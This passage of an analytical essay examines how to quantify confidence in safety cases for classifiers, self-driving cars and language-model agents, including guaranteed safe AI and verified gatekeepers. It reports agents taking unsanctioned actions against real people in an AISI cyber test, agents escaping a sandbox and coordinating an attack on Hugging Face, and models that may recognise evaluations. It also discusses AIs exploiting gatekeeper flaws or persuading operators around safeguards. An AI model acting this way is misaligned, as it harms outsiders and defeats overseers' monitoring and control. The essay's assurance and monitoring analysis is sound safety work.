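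The rule for separate parts of the risk has a different problem, which is that anyone who reads its result as confidence that the system is safe will be overconfident. In another example, the confidences for three kinds of hazardous event are 90%, 95% and 80%, and their shares of the risk are 60%, 30% and 10%. The weighted average, 90.5%, is the correct probability that the system will handle a single event whose kind is drawn at random according to those shares. But the probability that the system can handle all three kinds cannot exceed the lowest confidence, 80%. The difference between these two probabilities resembles the difference between a low pfd and perfection.

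These examples also weaken the defence that assessors settle soundness first. An assessor who has 80% confidence in a supporting claim and accepts it as true has applied an unstated threshold of 80% or lower. Searching for defeaters is worthwhile whether or not the numbers are meaningful, because it makes people look for specific faults and repair them, but the numbers still need to be justified.

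Eliminative argumentation relies even more on the search for faults. The assessor starts from the claim that the system is unsafe and tries to refute every reason for believing it. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the idea to Francis Bacon in 1620 and allow for it within Assurance 2.0, although they normally build a positive argument and use defeaters to challenge it. Eliminative argumentation has the same weakness as a list of hazards, since refuting every listed reason proves safety only if the list is complete.

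Belief functions can distinguish ignorance from balanced evidence, whereas a single probability of 50% could mean either. An assessor who knows nothing about a specification can leave all belief unassigned. Combining evidence is difficult, however, because Dempster's original rule assumes independent sources, and researchers have proposed many alternatives without agreeing on one. Bloomfield and Rushby consider these methods plausible for judging individual pieces of evidence but unsuitable for the logical steps that build on that evidence.

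Researchers continue to propose methods for assessing confidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) described the "calculus of confidence" as very much a research topic and said its answer would often be a word such as "adequate". *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) noted that a widely used diagram notation for assurance arguments still had a largely informal meaning. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes revising the numbers while the system operates, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adapts the categories of doubt in Assurance 2.0 to AI.

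### Whether experts can supply the numbers

All these methods need people to supply probabilities. Graydon and Holloway found only two attempts at an empirical test among the papers on the twelve techniques.

In one experiment, Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to judge steps in arguments on a five-point scale. The students worked in three groups, each with a different kind of step. When they judged the same conclusion again, their answers typically differed from their earlier ones by between 0.62 and 1.03 points, depending on the kind of step. The formula's predictions differed from the students' answers by between 0.66 and 1.10 points, so it predicted their judgements about as well as their own earlier answers did. However, Cyra and Górski had used the same data to set the formula's parameters, and the experiment could not show whether the students' judgements were correct.

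Nair and colleagues presented their technique to 21 safety experts and asked whether it would lead to more accurate assessments of evidence. Four strongly agreed, nine agreed and eight were neutral. Graydon and Holloway point out that people in such surveys may give the answer they think the researchers want, and that the experts had no data on accuracy on which to base their answers. Bloomfield and Rushby summarise more recent research by Diemert, Shortt and Weber, in which practitioners doubted that a number could express a nuanced assessment or that numerical methods gave trustworthy results.

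Neither of the two tests compared stated confidence with how often the claims were true, so neither measured calibration. The twelve techniques therefore have no calibration results, either for software failure probabilities or for confidence in an argument. Rushby's estimates for provers and formalisation are also untested expert judgements. Later measurements corrected the physicists who overstated the accuracy of their own, but an error in a specification may never be discovered.

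Graydon and Holloway suggest three tests for any future technique. Different people who apply it to the same argument should get similar results. Different but acceptable arguments for the same system should also give similar results. Finally, systems with higher calculated confidence should have fewer accidents. The last test is the most important, but it is also the hardest to carry out because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential.

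Researchers could measure the calibration of doubts about specifications without waiting for accidents. Reviewers could write down their doubt about each formal statement before an AI model searches it for mistakes. If they put the doubt at 1% for each of 50 statements and the model found three wrong, they would almost certainly have been overconfident, because well-calibrated reviewers would see three or more errors only about 1.4% of the time (if the errors were independent). If they had put it at 10⁻⁴, a single error would be even stronger evidence of overconfidence, because well-calibrated reviewers would see one or more only about 0.5% of the time. Finding no errors would be much weaker evidence of good calibration, because the model might have missed some and 50 statements are far too few to support a claim of 10⁻⁴.

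## Whether the statistical assumptions hold for adaptive and general-purpose AI

Even well-calibrated beliefs give a wrong failure probability if the formula that combines them with test results does not fit the system. The rule of three and most conservative Bayesian results assume that the software does not change, that demands and failures have clear definitions, and that test demands come from the operational profile. They also assume that outcomes are independent for a given failure rate, that nobody chooses demands to cause failures, and that someone notices every failure.

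A reactor protection system comes close to meeting these conditions. The next table compares three AI systems. The first is an image classifier that looks for cracks in photographs of a pressure vessel's welds and never changes after installation. The second is a self-driving car whose maker keeps updating it. The third is an agent that is built on a general-purpose language model and uses a computer to do whatever task a person gives it.

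| Assumption | Weld classifier | Self-driving car | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software does not change | Yes | Only between updates | No, and its memory and tools also alter its behaviour |
| Demands and failures are definable | Yes | Mostly (a mile, a fatal crash) | Only for narrow tasks |
| Tests match the operational profile | While cameras and welds stay the same | Roughly, on familiar roads | No |
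| Outcomes are independent | Roughly | Doubtful, since cars share software and weather | No, if agents can communicate |
| No adversary | Usually | Usually | No |
| Failures are noticed | Not until a weld leaks | Yes, for fatal crashes | Often not |

### A classifier that stays the same

Test photographs may come from a few well-lit factories, while the classifier will work in many others. Researchers have proposed correcting for this by combining the operational profile with measurements of robustness. They divide possible images into cells, each so small that every image in it should get the same label. Let wᵢ be the probability that a photograph taken in use falls in cell i, and λᵢ the fraction of that cell that the classifier labels wrongly. The chance of a wrong label on a random photograph taken in use is the sum over all cells of wᵢ × λᵢ. A robustness proof for a cell shows that its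 λᵢ is zero, and tests can estimate λᵢ where no proof succeeds.

Suppose proofs cover the cells that receive 99.9% of photographs, and the classifier is wrong on 5% of the rest. Its failure probability is 0.001 × 0.05, or 5 × 10⁻⁵. If a new camera sends 2% of photographs to the unproved cells, the failure probability rises to 10⁻³, although neither the classifier nor the proofs have changed.

This method relaxes one assumption, since test images no longer have to arrive in the right proportions. But images have far too many cells to examine, as even a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible forms. Assessors therefore have to sample cells and estimate the weights from a compressed description of the images. The method also still requires fixed software, a clear right answer and no adversary. For example, a welder who wants to hide a crack and can choose the lighting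 will look for the 5% of a cell that the classifier gets wrong.

### Mileage for self-driving cars

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, extended conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to autonomous cars. They treat each mile as a demand and a fatal accident as a failure. American drivers had about 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ fatalities per mile in 2013. Researchers at the RAND Corporation had used the reasoning behind the rule of three to calculate that a car needs 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as a human driver.

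CBI lets the assessor add a belief. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the developers aim for a car a hundred times safer than a human driver, and the assessor has a confidence θ, before road testing, that they have succeeded. This confidence might come from a simple safety subsystem that can bring the car to a stop and that engineers can verify by conventional means. If there are no fatalities, the worst prior puts θ exactly at the goal g and the rest just above the claimed rate p. After n miles, the odds in favour of the claim are θ/(1 − θ) × e^(n(p − g)). Confidence of 95% means odds of 19, so

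n = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − g).

| Prior confidence that the car meets its goal | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The 10% and 90% rows are Zhao and colleagues' results, and the other two follow from the formula. In the last row, an assessor who is already 95% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs no road testing to claim that it is as safe as a human driver. Zhao and colleagues regard how to justify a strong enough prior belief as an unsolved problem. CBI is easier to use for modest claims. For a vehicle that inspects offshore rigs, 90% prior confidence that it meets a goal of 10⁻⁴ failures per mile reduces the testing needed to support a claim of 10⁻³ from about 3,000 failure-free miles to about 830.

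Earlier versions of CBI covered only failure-free tests, but a large fleet will eventually have a fatal accident. In one example with a single fatality and θ at 90%, it takes 3.9 billion miles to support a rate of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. The result is also sensitive to the lowest fatality rate the assessor considers possible, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. At 10⁻¹², the same calculation gives about 2.2 billion miles, and few assessors could say which value is right.

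The method still assumes that every mile carries the same, independent chance of a fatality. Zhao and colleagues accept that this may not hold for a car that learns. They suggest that it could be a reasonable first approximation if the safety subsystem prevents most accidents and stays the same while the rest of the software changes. But they also point out that an updated driving system will put the subsystem in different emergencies. Each update therefore changes the subsystem's operational profile, even if its code stays the same.

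Another approach is to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate the trend in reliability as developers fix faults. Zhao and colleagues fitted several of these models to 51 months of Waymo road tests with 528 disengagements, in which a human driver took over. After correcting the models for past bias, they estimated a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. Such models are useful for planning tests, but they cannot support a safety claim about the latest version, because if the newest update made the car much worse, the forecast would stay the same until the next failure.

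### Estimating rare outputs of language models

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce thousands of refusals and one harmful answer. Each request therefore has its own probability of failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

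To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the change by weighting each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose harmful answers have a total probability of 10⁻⁴ in the original model and 10⁻¹ in the altered one. Of 500 samples from the altered model, about 50 will be harmful. If each has a weight of 0.001, the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or 10⁻⁴. Ordinary sampling would produce only about one harmful answer in 10,000. In their experiments, importance sampling matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

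Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by training an altered copy of the model to produce them. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷ in the smaller of their two models, 128 samples were enough to keep 95% of estimates within a factor of about 16 on average. But they could test the method only on events whose probabilities they could establish independently, such as the appearance of particular tokens (words or parts of words), and the models had only 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

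Both methods estimate a probability for one fixed request, and that probability can change greatly with the wording. Angell and colleagues had another AI model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request, the worst rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 28%. If users were equally likely to use each of the 26 versions, the average chance would be at least 1.1%, more than 80,000 times the estimate for the original. A precise estimate for one phrasing is of little use to an assessor who does not know how people will phrase their requests.

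Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address the variation between requests by extrapolating from the worst ones in a small sample. They found that if p is the failure probability of the worst request among n, −log p tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ p has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 requests and 1.8 for 100,000, so the worst request in 100,000 would cause a failure about 1.7% of the time.

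When Jones and colleagues forecast misuse at 90,000 requests from 900, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their forecasts of the worst request in the misuse tests, 72% were within a factor of ten, 34% were too low, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. Such forecasts can help developers decide where to look, but they miss too badly too often to provide a conservative bound.

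These forecasts keep most of the old assumptions: that the model is fixed, that the sample and the later requests come from the same distribution, and that attackers do not adapt to the answers they get. Most of the misuse forecasts also estimated only the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which leaves out other ways of giving the same information. Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts for unseen requests, but they split a set of rephrased requests at random, so nearly every "unseen" request had close rephrasings in the sample. Their method also depends on an AI judge to recognise harm, and they tested it only on single exchanges with models that do not reason at length before answering. An agent, by contrast, may take thousands of steps, and each result it receives changes what it is likely to do next.

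### A measured failure rate for agents

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cyber security challenge for AI agents on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet in 10 runs. That is a rate of 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.0% to 14.6% if the runs were independent. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

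The rate applies to a mixture of models that no one will deploy. Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The intervals in the next table again assume independence.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
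| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.07% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

If AISI had run each of the seven models equally often, and each model's rate had stayed the same, the overall figure would have been 3.4%. The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity, and neither the models nor the configurations were on general sale. In some runs, the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route to the solution. AISI therefore rightly declines to say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

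The count also depends on how a failure is defined. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in the 10 runs, but most came from a single line of activity by one agent. An assessor could defend counting the 19 actions, the 10 runs or a handful of episodes. There is no such choice for a reactor trip, because people agree beforehand that the rods must drop. AISI had not anticipated behaviour this extensive or severe, and its staff identified the failures by reading the records afterwards.

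### Agents that influence one another

The ten runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and also left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The intervals above are therefore too narrow by an unknown amount.

Dependence was much stronger in the attack on Hugging Face that same month. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they had exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files on a shared board. If each agent had decided independently, the participation rate would be 58%, with a margin of about 3 percentage points either way. If instead any two agents' decisions have a correlation of ρ, then n agents give only as much information about the underlying rate as

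n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones.

| Correlation between agents | Equivalent number of independent agents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 |
| 0.01 | 92 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 |

With a correlation of 0.1, the margin grows from 3 percentage points to about 31. The correlation cannot be estimated from a single incident, because that requires several separate groups of agents.

The same problem affects records with no failures. If none of the 1,200 agents had joined an attack, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on the failure probability at 0.25% per agent. But if one persuasive message can recruit hundreds of agents, the record is only a single trial in which no such message appeared, and the 95% upper bound is 95%.

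Correlation also changes the risk that a given failure probability poses to people outside the system. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of misbehaving. If they are independent, there is a 70% chance that at least one misbehaves, and almost no chance that more than a few do. If they all act alike, there is a 99.9% chance that none misbehave and a 0.1% chance that all 1,200 do. The expected number of misbehaving agents is 1.2 in both cases, but defenders who can handle one may be unable to handle 1,200 at once.

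### Tests that a model may recognise

Given identical inputs, a valve controller behaves the same way whether a surge is real or simulated, but a language model may behave differently if its inputs contain clues that it is being tested. In October 2026 Anthropic and AISI each published further analyses of the incident in AISI's tests. Newer models had behaved much better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI could not rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the evaluation.

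Let a be the fraction of tests that a model recognises. Suppose it never fails in those, and behaves in the others exactly as it would in use. Of n tests, only (1 − a)n then provide any information about real use. Suppose also that monitoring detects only a fraction d of the failures. If n tests show no failure, the 95% upper bound becomes

3 / (n × (1 − a) × d).

| Tests recognised | Failures detected | Bound after 30,000 clean tests |
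|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0.01% |
| 90% | All | 0.1% |
| 90% | Half | 0.2% |
| 99% | Half | 2% |
| All | Any share | None |

A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it would be in use, because it may do things to people it thinks are fictional that it would not do to people it believed to be real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes an agent whose written reasoning judged that the website it was using was probably real, but which appears to have treated the developers it found there as part of the exercise. AISI describes its evidence on what the agent believed as mixed, so both the direction and the size of the bias are unclear.

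The fraction of failures detected, d, is uncertain too. AISI's agents misbehaved between 25 and 28 July, but nobody was watching the runs with tools built to catch such behaviour. The institute learned of it when general security monitoring flagged traffic through an anonymity network. Afterwards AISI scanned about 40,000 records of past evaluations for anything similar, according to iTnews. Testers can estimate d by planting known failures among the records and counting how many the monitors find. However, this measures detection only for the kinds of failure they thought to plant, and a capable model may hide its failures better than testers hide the planted ones.

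### What can be repaired

Restricting the domain does the most to restore the statistical assumptions. If an agent can only sort invoices into folders, people can list the demands on it and the ways it can fail. For a more general agent, engineers can restrict what it can reach. AISI is adding finer controls on internet access to its simulated networks and now wants evaluators to limit in advance what an agent could do if it went beyond its task. The safety claim can then rest on the barrier, which is ordinary software that engineers can verify and test, and depends much less on what the agent chooses to do. These restrictions make the agent less useful, and they don't remove the doubt about the environment model, as the escape from OpenAI's sandbox showed.

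Monitoring for drift can show that the operational profile has changed, but it is slow to detect changes in the frequency of rare demands. Suppose a dangerous kind of demand doubles in frequency from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. After 90,000 demands, about 18 of that kind will have occurred instead of the expected 9, an excess of three standard deviations. If the system fails on every demand of that kind, it will have failed about 18 times before the change is clear. Drift monitoring is much better at catching large shifts, such as a new camera that alters every photograph.

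A manufacturer can also repeat the assessment after each update, but collecting the evidence may take longer than the update lasts. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would need 69 days to cover 69 million miles, so a maker that issues monthly updates would never finish assessing one version before releasing the next. Evidence from the previous version helps only if the assessor is very sure that the update did no harm. Under the formula in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020), if the old version is known to have a pfd of 10⁻⁴ and the assessor is 99% sure that the new one is no worse, the new version's expected pfd could still be about 1% before anyone tests it. Language-model agents are easier to retest than cars because testers can run thousands of copies at once, but the testers then need to keep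 those tests separate from one another.

Salako and Zhao's *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives a worst-case treatment of dependent outcomes that suits a protection system whose failures may come several in a row. That treatment does not describe agents that recruit one another, and there is barely any evidence for setting the correlation for such agents. Isolating the agents would make their outcomes closer to independent, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were already supposed to be isolated.

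Three of the assumptions have no known fix for an agent that remains general-purpose. Nobody can write down the operational profile of a system that people use for anything they like, and the profile changes as people discover what the system can do. An average failure rate does not describe the risk from an attacker who keeps rewording a request until it works, and the forecasts of worst-case requests cover only attackers who do not adapt. Testers also cannot confirm how many tests a model recognises, because it may recognise a test without showing it. Records of real use would avoid this last problem, but collecting them exposes people to the risk that the tests were meant to measure.

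## AI safety claims that rest on these probabilities

Developers could try to prove that a general-purpose AI is safe if tests cannot show it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argued in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that safety-critical AI systems need quantitative safety guarantees, and that tests alone cannot provide them. They called their family of proposals "guaranteed safe AI".

### The three parts of a guarantee

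A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification, according to the world model. The certificate can be a proof that no violation will occur, or a proven upper limit on the probability of one.

Suppose an AI runs the gas plant that contains the pressure vessel and asks to open an inlet. The specification might limit the probability that the pressure exceeds 8 bar in the next hour to one in a million. The inlet opens only if the verifier can prove that this limit will be met, using a model of the pipes, pumps, valves and staff. This world model is an environment model, but it has to cover everything relevant that the AI could affect, including people.

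Dalrymple and colleagues grade versions of each part by how much safety they would provide, and they discuss the weaknesses of each.

| Part | Weak version | Strong version | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model proved faithful to the laws of physics | People and other complex systems |
| Safety specification | Human judges' intuitions | A formal statement of everything people might want | "Harm" is vague, and substitutes for it can fail |
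| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for a person to check | Proofs take a great deal of skilled work |

They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable. Instead, the model can allow a set of behaviours, and the verifier must prove safety for all of them. At the gas plant, for example, the model could allow operators to press any button at any time. This resembles the caution of conservative Bayesian inference and has a similar drawback, because the more behaviours the model allows, the fewer useful actions the verifier can prove safe.

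Their main worry about specifications was Goodhart's law. A measure that normally tracks what people want may stop doing so when a capable system optimises for it. For example, an AI that must keep the pressure reading below 8 bar could tamper with the sensor. They were more hopeful about the verifier, because they expected AI to do much of the proving. The 180 million lines of proofs that Claude wrote in 2026 suggest they were right.

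They have a good reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model, which is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and they write theirs down. They also argue that if an AI can plan well enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because an AI can be dangerous with a model that is only good enough for one plan, and a guarantee needs a model that covers every plan.

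They add that a world model can include doubt about itself. In their simple example, if the model's probability of being wrong is at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps should hold in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of 10⁻⁷ and a million steps, that is 90%. The formula suits disturbances that arise afresh at each step, but an omitted fact, such as that a sensor pipe can freeze, makes the model wrong from the start. If there is a 5% chance of such an error, ε is at least 0.05, and the formula's lower bound is only 0.6% after 100 steps. Yet if nothing else can go wrong, the proof still has a 95% chance of holding. An assessor should therefore count lasting errors once, not once per step.

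Because the model may be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring it while the AI runs and keeping a trustworthy backup system ready to take over.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple led an attempt to build such tools at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. The programme, Safeguarded AI, began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and so to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper.

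ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has changed both its methods and its aim. It cancelled a planned strand of machine-learning research because its leaders expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the same capabilities soon (ARIA, 2025). The £18 million set aside for that research went to tools for modelling and proof. In May 2026 the programme's new director, Nora Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. On its *Safeguarded AI* web page, ARIA announces £22 million for eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure.

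Ammann's thesis proposes that specifications should be able to include an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would happen if the system did nothing. The limit would depend on the application, and the thesis sets no target for the probability of failure. A single figure for the whole programme would mean little, since acceptable risk differs between a power grid and a clinical trial. Ammann also expects that, as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will increasingly have to place their trust in the specifications and the assumptions around them.

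### An untrusted AI behind a verified gatekeeper

Littlewood and Rushby's result for two channels seems to suit this arrangement. Let the AI be the complex channel and the gatekeeper the simple one, which approves or blocks each action. If the AI proposes something harmful on one request in a hundred, and the gatekeeper has a probability of non-perfection (pnp) of 10⁻³, the chance of harm on a random request is at most

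10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵.

This bound is useful only if the gatekeeper is simple enough to be perfect. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) argues that engineers cannot understand machine-learning components well enough to rely on them in critical roles, so they should guard them with simpler systems. But many gatekeepers need machine learning themselves. A gatekeeper that stops a car from hitting pedestrians must first recognise pedestrians, and Bloomfield and Rushby's *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) argues that nobody can assure the accuracy of a world model built by such a perception system. The gatekeeper's pnp is then close to 1, and the bound is hardly better than the AI's own failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby call guaranteed safe AI speculative.

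People must also be able to specify the harm. "The pressure never passes 8 bar" is easy to write as a formula, but "this advice will not hurt the person who reads it" is not. Even at the gas plant, a gatekeeper that enforces only the vessel's pressure limit would not stop the AI from venting gas into an occupied building.

The AI must have no way around the gatekeeper either. The valve stays shut until a person resets it with a key, so an AI that can talk to the operators could persuade one of them to turn it. If the chance of harm by such a route is 10⁻³ per request, the bound becomes 10⁻³ + 10⁻⁵, and the unguarded route accounts for 99% of it. OpenAI's agents found a route of this kind when they left their sandbox in July 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from this that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live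 internet access, monitors them, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape.

The product bound may not hold if the AI can study the gatekeeper. Its proof assumes that the AI is no more likely to propose something harmful when the gatekeeper is flawed than when it is perfect. That is reasonable for a plant computer, which does not look for flaws in its backup, but an AI could behave well unless it finds a flaw, and then always exploit it. Such an AI would have an excellent test record behind a sound gatekeeper, but the chance of harm could be as high as the gatekeeper's pnp. In the example that is 10⁻³ per request, a hundred times the product. Hiding the gatekeeper's code from the AI should help, but nobody knows by how much.

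A gatekeeper that demands a proof for every action will also block some provably safe actions, because its search for proofs has to stop somewhere. Kang and Kim prove that any search with a fixed limit will miss proofs of infinitely many provable statements, however good the AI is at finding proofs. Refusing to open a gas inlet usually does little harm, but a car on a motorway cannot simply stop, which is one reason Dalrymple and colleagues want a backup system.

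### A guarantee with a tenth of doubt

Suppose an assessor puts the doubt about a proof at 10⁻⁴, and the doubts about the specification and the world model at 5% each. For a system that deals with the open world, 5% is not especially pessimistic, given the 22% error rate in the reviewed *Annals* statements. By the union bound, the doubt about the guarantee is at most

0.0001 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 10.01%.

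The next table shows how this bound responds to changes in each doubt.

| Change to the example | Bound on the doubt |
|---|---|
| None | 10.01% |
| Proof certainly sound | 10.00% |
| Proof doubt raised to 1% | 11.00% |
| Specification doubt halved | 7.51% |
| Specification and model doubts both cut to 0.5% | 1.01% |

Even a perfect proof would leave a 10% doubt. A gatekeeper with these doubts would have a pnp of about 0.1, so the product bound would show only a tenfold reduction in harm. The doubt also outweighs any very small probability that a verifier certifies, as in Ord and colleagues' formula. If the chance of harm under a void guarantee is 1%, a certified probability of 10⁻⁹ becomes about 10⁻³.

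### A million copies share the same doubt

Developers often run many copies of one AI system. Every copy relies on the same proof and the same specification, so an error in the specification affects all of them, and the doubt does not average out across copies.

Suppose a developer deploys a million copies of a verified system, with a 10% probability that the guarantee is void. If it is void, each copy has a one in a thousand chance of a serious failure during the year. The next table compares this with an imaginary case in which each copy has a separately written specification, model and proof, and their errors are independent.

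| | Separate doubt for each copy | One doubt shared by all |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of no failures | Practically zero | 90% |
| Chance of more than 900 failures | Practically zero | 10% |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 300 |

If the doubt about each copy were separate, the number of failures would almost certainly be between 60 and 140, and an insurer could plan for that many. There will probably be no failures if all the copies share the same doubt, but there is a 10% chance of about a thousand, and adding copies raises that number without lowering the chance.

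Because the copies share one doubt, a few of them can provide evidence about all the others. If the guarantee were void, 3,000 copies would have only a 5% chance of running for a year without a failure, so such a record would reduce the doubt from 10% to about 0.5%. A developer could therefore release the system in stages, much as aircraft makers do in Rushby's account of certification. The calculation assumes that someone notices every failure and that the later copies work in similar conditions. It also doesn't hold if one event can trigger the fault everywhere, as when an attacker discovers it and exploits it on every copy in a day.

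Doubt about the world model is only partly shared. All the copies have the same model, but an assumption such as "the sensor pipe never freezes" may be true in Singapore and false in Norway. A year of good results in Singapore would be weak evidence about plants in Norway.

### Confidence in frontier AI safety cases

Few claims about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, rest on a formal proof. Developers are starting to write safety cases, which combine many kinds of evidence. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues applied the calculations of Assurance 2.0 to a small part of a safety case. Its main claim is that if someone uses the AI for a new type of cyberattack, the developer will detect it and take the AI offline within seven days. Three claims support this: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety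 case within five more days, and the AI goes offline within one more day.

The calculation needs seven probabilities. Three measure how well the evidence supports each of these claims, three cover the conditions under which that evidence counts, and one covers the step that combines the claims. With illustrative values between 60% and 90%, multiplying them gives 17% confidence in the seven-day claim. Adding the doubts gives a total above 100%, so the guaranteed minimum confidence is zero. Adding doubts does not assume independence, although Barrett and colleagues write that it does. To reach 95% confidence by either method, all seven values would have to be about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues thought this would be extremely difficult, and a complete safety case has many more parts.

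They also found a problem specific to new kinds of attack. Nobody can test an AI for attacks that no one has thought of, so the safety case relies on monitoring after release. But any doubt about the monitoring needs its own risk assessment, which again requires someone to judge those unforeseen attacks.

OpenAI took up safety cases after its agents attacked Hugging Face. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's aspiration is for this documentation to amount to a full safety case, but it accepts that such cases are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new behaviour.

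According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines also require a different staff member to look for flaws in the safety case and separately assess the risk in a dissent report. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

Developers have stated the standard for passing such reviews mainly in words. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that it evaluates at each stage whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". Anthropic's safety levels, as Dalrymple and colleagues summarised them in 2024, were also defined in words. The third level covered systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Barrett and colleagues pointed out that frontier AI had no standard like aviation's, so each developer had to decide how much assurance was enough.

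### Whether to use numbers at all

Numbers are easiest to justify when people use them to decide where to work next. In the example with 10% doubt, the doubt about the specification is 500 times that about the proof. Both estimates could be badly wrong and the specification would still deserve more attention. Closer comparisons are less reliable. In Barrett and colleagues' example, resolving a doubt about how fast monitoring works would raise the overall confidence from 17% to 25%, while resolving one about taking the AI offline would raise it only to 20%. This order depends on a guess that resolving the first doubt would raise one input from 60% to 85%. If the input rose only to 65%, the order would reverse. A ranking also leaves out any doubt that nobody has listed.

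Critics object that the numbers look more precise than they are. An executive who hears "95% confident" may not realise that the figure combines seven guesses, some of them about future attackers. Barrett and colleagues report that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such calculations mainly for less critical systems, so the method is trusted least for the systems whose failure would do the most harm. Barrett and colleagues tried to make the guesses more reproducible by having AI models act as a panel of experts. Outsiders can repeat this process more easily, but a model may give the same wrong answer each time.

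The best answer to the critics is that verbal judgments rest on the same guesses without stating them. Two reviewers might both call a set of protections "sufficient" when one thinks the chance of a serious escape is 1% and the other thinks it is 20%. If the team that writes a safety case and the author of the dissent report each had to state a range, a gap like that would be visible before the vote. Even inaccurate ranges would be useful in this way, but nobody should multiply them together and present the result as the risk.

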